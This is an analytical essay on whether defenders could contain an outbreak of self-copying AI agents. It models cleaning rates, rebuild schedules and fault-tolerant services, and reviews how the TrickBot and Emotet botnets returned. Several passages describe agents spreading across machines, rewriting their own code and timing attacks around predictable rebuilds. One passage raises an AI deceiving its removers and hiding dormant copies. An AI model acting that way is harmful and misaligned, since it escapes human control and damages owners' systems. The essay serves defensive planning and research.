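A doubling time of 1.6 days, the slower of the two Toronto estimates, gives a *β* of about 0.43 a day. If people cleaned machines after ten days, about 77% of vulnerable machines would stay infected. Ten days is not a pessimistic choice, because companies take a median of ten days just to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. To end the outbreak by cleaning alone, people would have to clean the average machine within about 2.3 days of infection.

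The alternative is to protect machines so that the agents can't get back in. If a share *p* of the machines has lasting protection, the infected share settles at 1 − *p* − *δ*/*β*, or at zero if that is negative. With ten-day cleaning, about 77% of machines would need lasting protection to end the outbreak. This equals the share that would stay infected without protection, because growth stops once an agent can newly capture only 23% of its targets, whether the other 77% are infected or protected.

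| Average time until cleaning | No machines protected | Half protected | 80% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Dies out | Dies out | Dies out |
| 5 days | 53% infected | 3% infected | Dies out |
| 10 days | 77% infected | 27% infected | Dies out |
| 30 days | 92% infected | 42% infected | 12% infected |

Cleaning and protection work much better together. Five-day cleaning alone would leave 53% of machines infected, and protecting half of them without any cleaning would leave 50%, but doing both would leave only about 3%.

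The effect of a single large clean-up would not last. *Steady-state analysis of networked epidemic models* (2023) states that when *β* is greater than *δ*, the infected share ends up at the same level unless it starts at zero. If defenders cleaned enough machines in one weekend to leave only one in 10,000 infected, then went back to ten-day cleaning, the outbreak would return to half its former size within about four weeks.

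Even a successful effort can take a long time. If machines are cleaned in two days and none are protected, an outbreak of 10,000 machines would take more than four months to shrink to one. People would have to keep working at emergency speed long after news coverage had stopped.

### How protection wears away

Protection rarely lasts against agents that look for new ways in. Guan and colleagues expect agents like theirs to start exploiting a new flaw within hours of its publication, so a machine that was safe in March may be vulnerable again in April.

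Suppose defenders have protected 85% of machines, above the 77% threshold they need with ten-day cleaning. If newly discovered weaknesses reopen a tenth of those machines each month, protection falls to 76.5% in the first month, which is below the threshold, and any surviving copy can start a new outbreak. To stay at 85%, defenders would have to protect 8.5% of all the machines again every month, or 1.7 million if 20 million machines are vulnerable.

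Even reaching 77% would be hard, since 30% of Windows computers still lacked the single patch against Conficker nearly three months after Microsoft released it.

Some defences only make a machine harder to enter, and the Toronto agents kept retrying difficult machines. A machine with a 90% chance of resisting each attack has only a 35% chance of resisting ten. Such defences are still useful because they lower *β*. Halving it would give people 4.7 days to clean the average machine instead of 2.3.

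### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats all machines as equally well maintained. Suppose people clean 90% of machines one day after infection but never clean the other 10%. The neglected machines would all end up infected and keep attacking the rest. About 6% of the well-kept machines would be infected at any time, and the agents would recapture each well-kept machine roughly every two weeks. An organisation that cleans its computers quickly could still have to keep cleaning them indefinitely because other people's machines stay infected.

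It also assumes that every machine can reach every other. Dividing networks into segments slows the agents, so the true figures could be better. But a few machines on the internet have an enormous number of connections. *Networking* (2011) describes Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's finding that on networks with very uneven connections, there may be no infection rate low enough for a virus to die out. They linked this to how computer viruses persist at low levels on the internet despite antivirus software. This is a reason to protect heavily connected systems first in an outbreak, including the servers that manage logins or distribute software.

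A fixed cleaning rate also requires the number of people doing the cleaning to grow with the outbreak, but in practice staff are limited. A response team that can clean 5,000 machines a day could shrink an outbreak of 10,000 machines, which would add about 4,300 a day, but not one of 12,000. An unchecked outbreak would grow from 10,000 machines to 12,000 in about ten hours.

Scarce GPUs would help the defenders, but the equation leaves this out because it assumes that each captured machine adds equally to the attack, whether or not it has a GPU. If the captured GPUs could support only 1,000 successful attacks a day, and people cleaned each machine after ten days, the outbreak would level off at about 10,000 machines, even if millions more were vulnerable. Growth in the Toronto tests was nearly linear, so the 77% is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

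### Rebuilding when nobody knows who is in control

Defenders often can't tell which machines the agents hold, so they may rebuild machines regularly even when nothing looks wrong. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game between a defender and an attacker competing to control the same system. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but neither can see who is in control without moving. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus a penalty for moving, averaged over time.

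A defender's move could be reinstalling a server or changing a password. Reinstalling is more useful than patching, because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who got in through a flaw nobody knew about.

The best timing for rebuilds depends on what the attacker can learn. If neither side finds out when the other acts, rebuilding at regular intervals from a random starting time works better than other schedules with the same average frequency. But an attacker who discovers when the last rebuild happened can predict the next one and retake the machine straight after it. If a company rebuilds a server every Sunday at midnight and the agents retake it an hour later, the agents control it more than 99% of the time.

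Rebuilding at random intervals prevents the attacker from timing its attacks around a predictable schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues examine intervals drawn from an exponential distribution, where the time since the last rebuild gives no information about when the next will come. The attacker's best response is then to attack at regular intervals and ignore what it has learned. In their experiments, the defender did even better when it waited a fixed minimum time after each rebuild before starting the random wait.

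How much this helps depends on how often the agents attack. If *x* is the average number of rebuilds between one attack and the next, and every attack succeeds at once, the agents control the machine for a share (1 − e^(−*x*))/*x* of the time:

| Average time between rebuilds, at random | Time between attacks | Share of time the agents have control |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 93% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 63% |
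| 1 day | 7 days | 14% |

So a random schedule is a clear improvement on a predictable one, but weekly rebuilding still does little against agents that attack every day.

In the FlipIt study's most hopeful result, a defender who moves fast enough can make the attacker give up, because attacking takes more resources than it gains. This works only if the defender's moves take far fewer resources than the attacker's. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore see great potential in virtual machines, which staff can replace from a clean copy far more easily than they can reinstall a physical computer. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply the FlipIt game to replacing virtual machines and to changing passwords and encryption keys.

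It's doubtful that AI agents would give up in this way. Guan and colleagues argue that attackers pay nothing extra to run an attack on stolen computers. That isn't quite right for the agents, because a GPU working on one target can't work on another at the same time. If retaking a machine takes hundreds of model calls and the defender rebuilds it every few hours, agents trying to spread would do better to attack other machines. Fast rebuilding may therefore protect the organisation that does it while sending the agents to other organisations.

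Agents might also be good at discovering a schedule. *QFlip* (2019) describes a FlipIt player that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to decide when to move. An attacker can also find out whether a stolen password has been changed by trying to log in with it, while the owner doesn't learn from changing it whether anyone had stolen it.

FlipIt concerns one system, but real defenders have to divide their time among many. In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), both players have a limited budget and the attacker sees everything the defender does, which is closer to an outbreak. The paper includes a method for finding a nearly optimal defense schedule even when the defender has to announce it in advance.

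In all these games, a defender's move gives the defender back control of the system. A rebuild that leaves a stolen key valid or the same flaw open does not count as such a move, as OpenAI found when its agents were back on the internet 47 hours after it rebuilt their package server.

### Services that survive a partial takeover

A few systems, such as the one that decides who can log in, are so important that even a short takeover would be dangerous. Castro and Liskov show in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* how such a service can keep giving correct answers while an attacker controls part of it.

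The service runs on several computers, called replicas, that all process the same requests. A user accepts an answer only when enough replicas return the same one. The service is safe while fewer than a third of the replicas are compromised, so it can tolerate one compromised replica out of four, or two out of seven.

If replicas were never rebuilt, a patient attacker could compromise them one at a time over the service's whole lifetime and would eventually control the third needed to defeat it. Castro and Liskov therefore restart and check each replica regularly, even if it seems healthy, because a compromised one may behave normally until the attacker needs it. The attacker then has to capture a third of the replicas within a short window, which was between 2 and 10 minutes in their tests. The restarts had little effect on the service's speed.

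The rebuilding has to be beyond the attacker's control. Each replica has a timer that hands control to a small recovery program, stored in memory the attacker can't alter. A separate security chip holds the replica's secret key, so the attacker can't copy the key and impersonate the replica later. The replicas take turns restarting, since restarting too many at once would interrupt the service. A recovering replica also checks its data and replaces anything corrupt with a verified copy from other replicas.

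Suppose four replicas are each under constant attack by a separate AI agent, and that break-ins happen at random times, taking 2.3 days on average. Each replica has about a 0.3% chance of being captured in any ten-minute window. If the break-ins are independent, the agents would capture two replicas in the same window about three times a year. With seven replicas, they would need to capture three in the same window, which would happen about once in 20 years.

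These figures no longer hold if the replicas share a weakness. If one successful attack in ten compromised all four replicas at once, the agents would take over the service about 60 times a year. Castro and Liskov say their method isn't useful when replicas tend to fail together. They suggest giving the replicas different operating systems, software, locations and administrators.

Such variety would hinder agents less than it would an ordinary worm. The replicas would also need separate passwords, because the Toronto agents shared every password they found with all the other copies.

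Restarting every ten minutes might also interrupt an agent that is copying a full model, which took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade tests. An agent that borrows a GPU elsewhere has much less to install and might finish between restarts.

Few organisations could run ordinary office computers this way, but the method makes sense for the handful of services that everyone else's recovery depends on, including login systems, the keys that sign software updates, and the lists of trusted software.

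### Botnets that came back

TrickBot and Emotet, two of the largest botnets ever, both returned after international operations against them. People ran both botnets, so they are an imperfect test of how AI agents would behave, but the operators did adapt to defenders' actions.

The TrickBot malware stole bank details and later delivered ransomware for other criminals. It had infected more than a million devices since late 2016, according to Microsoft (2020). On 12 October 2020, Microsoft acted against it with a court order and help from security and telecoms companies. The US military's Cyber Command ran a separate operation at about the same time. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* reports that several companies at first saw little sign of a major effect.

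Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by 18 October, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 servers they first identified as sending instructions to infected machines. Trickbot's operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of those. The seven original servers still running were infected household and office devices, mainly routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off their owners.

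Microsoft could identify a new TrickBot server, find the company hosting it, settle the legal basis and shut it down in less than three hours. If each new server lasted about three hours, 59 servers in six days would mean only one or two running at any moment, which fits with only one still being active. So while the campaign lasted, defenders were removing servers as fast as the operators could add them. Microsoft had to keep going back to court for new orders, and its stated aim was to disrupt TrickBot around the US election on 3 November.

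TrickBot recovered after losing 94% of its known servers. Over roughly the next year, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point counted more than 140,000 new victims in 149 countries. TrickBot was the most common malware on their list in May, June and September 2021. The 140,000 comes from one company's observations and can't be compared directly with the earlier million, so it doesn't show how much smaller TrickBot had become.

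Emotet had controlled more than 1.5 million machines by the time police forces in several countries took it down in January 2021. It disappeared until 15 November 2021, when machines infected with TrickBot began installing a new version, which then spread through emails with infected attachments. Ladutska and colleagues estimated that its activity soon reached at least half the January level. The new version used different encryption and new ways of tricking people into installing it.

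Emotet restarted from another botnet's machines, so even a perfect clean-up of the original infections would not have prevented its return. An AI agent outbreak could also restart, because anyone with a saved copy of the harness and an open-weight model could release it again. Even after reaching zero infections, defenders would have to keep cleaning and protecting machines well enough that a new release couldn't grow.

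Ladutska and colleagues conclude that it's easier to take down a botnet than to keep it down. Agents that need no central server would be harder even to take down, but those with no human operator may be less able to rebuild. The criminals behind TrickBot had money, partners and infected computers that defenders had never found, while these agents would have only what they had stolen or hidden.

### Whether agents would outpace recovery

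The best reason to expect agents to stay ahead of defenders is that they can change their methods without waiting for a programmer. Conficker's author took days or weeks to answer each defensive step with a new version. On several occasions, a Toronto agent rewrote its own code after a failed attack or copying attempt, without being told to improve itself. Thousands of copies could try different changes at once and share whatever worked.

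Agents could also hide. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI resisting removal might deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it, and might also leave dormant copies. Suppose defenders cleaned 10 million machines but left dormant copies on one in a thousand. If those 10,000 copies reactivated together and the other machines were unprotected, the outbreak could return to its old size in about 16 days. Nobody has tested this, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no means of surviving removal.

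Agents are limited mostly by bandwidth and hardware. The largest open-weight model in the Palisade tests is about 119 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. It also needs two high-end GPUs, which few reachable servers have. Smaller models need less, but agents using them would be somewhat less capable.

Air and colleagues list several signs that could reveal a copy, including large file transfers, unusual GPU activity and a newly started model server. They explain that defenders might miss these signs because AI companies move models around all the time, and the agents used several ordinary transfer methods and set up each copy differently. The signs should be much easier to spot at a dental practice than at a company that trains models. Defenders could search first wherever a GPU is doing language-model work that its owner can't explain.

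Defenders have AI too, and in some ways their job is easier. They can give an agent full access to their own systems and the source code, while an attacking agent has to work out what is there. But an attacker needs to find only one weakness, and defenders have to test each repair before installing it.

Defenders might benefit from early access to new models. Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents about giving trusted defenders a model four months before its files became public. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would reduce the risk from worms, compared with releasing the model to everyone at once. Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough, and some thought the eventual release would undo much of the benefit. Four months would be enough to find many flaws, but millions of machines would probably still be unpatched.

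The physical limits seem more likely to keep an outbreak small than to prevent it from returning. Scarce GPUs reduce the number of attacks each day, but one surviving copy with a GPU can restart the outbreak. Organisations that can rebuild quickly and replace their credentials have a good chance of staying clean, but neglected machines probably don't. Some may stay infected for years, as happened with Conficker.

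### When recovery would last, and how to find out

Under the equation, recovery lasts only if the average time until someone cleans an infected machine, multiplied by the share of machines without protection, is shorter than the time a copy needs to capture its next machine. If each capture takes 2.3 days, people would have about 23 days to clean each infected machine with 90% of machines protected, but less than five days with half protected.

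Defenders must close new weaknesses at least as fast as the agents find them, month after month. Each time they rebuild a machine, they must also cancel stolen passwords and keys, and someone has to clean or disconnect neglected machines. This work has to continue after the last visible infection, for longer than hidden copies are likely to stay dormant.

Researchers could test much of this on a network like the one in Toronto. Guan and colleagues have promised to publish their test environment but plan to share the agents only with approved researchers. Nobody cleaned any machines in the existing tests. In new tests, researchers could clean them after two, five or ten days and see whether the infected share settles near the levels in the table above. With only 33 machines, an outbreak could die out by chance, so the researchers would need many runs or a larger network.

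The tests should compare at least three kinds of repair: patching the flaw the agents used, rebuilding the machine, and rebuilding it while replacing every credential. The most useful measurement would be how long the agents take to recapture a cleaned machine compared with their first capture. If recapture is faster, the agents are learning from what happened and the simple equation is too optimistic. The tests should also introduce a new weakness every week, use real GPUs instead of a shared pool, and compare fixed rebuilding schedules with random ones.

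Large organisations could run a safer exercise without any self-copying agents. Before a recovery drill, a separate team would hide harmless markers, such as unused accounts, inactive programs or test keys, across the organisation's systems. The recovery team would then rebuild the systems as it would after an outbreak. After 30 and 90 days, the team that hid the markers would check how many remained or had returned from backups. If 300 markers placed at random were all gone, the organisation could be about 95% confident that its methods miss fewer than 1% of such items. It would still learn little about how well those methods work against an agent that moves while people are looking for it, which only the laboratory tests could measure.
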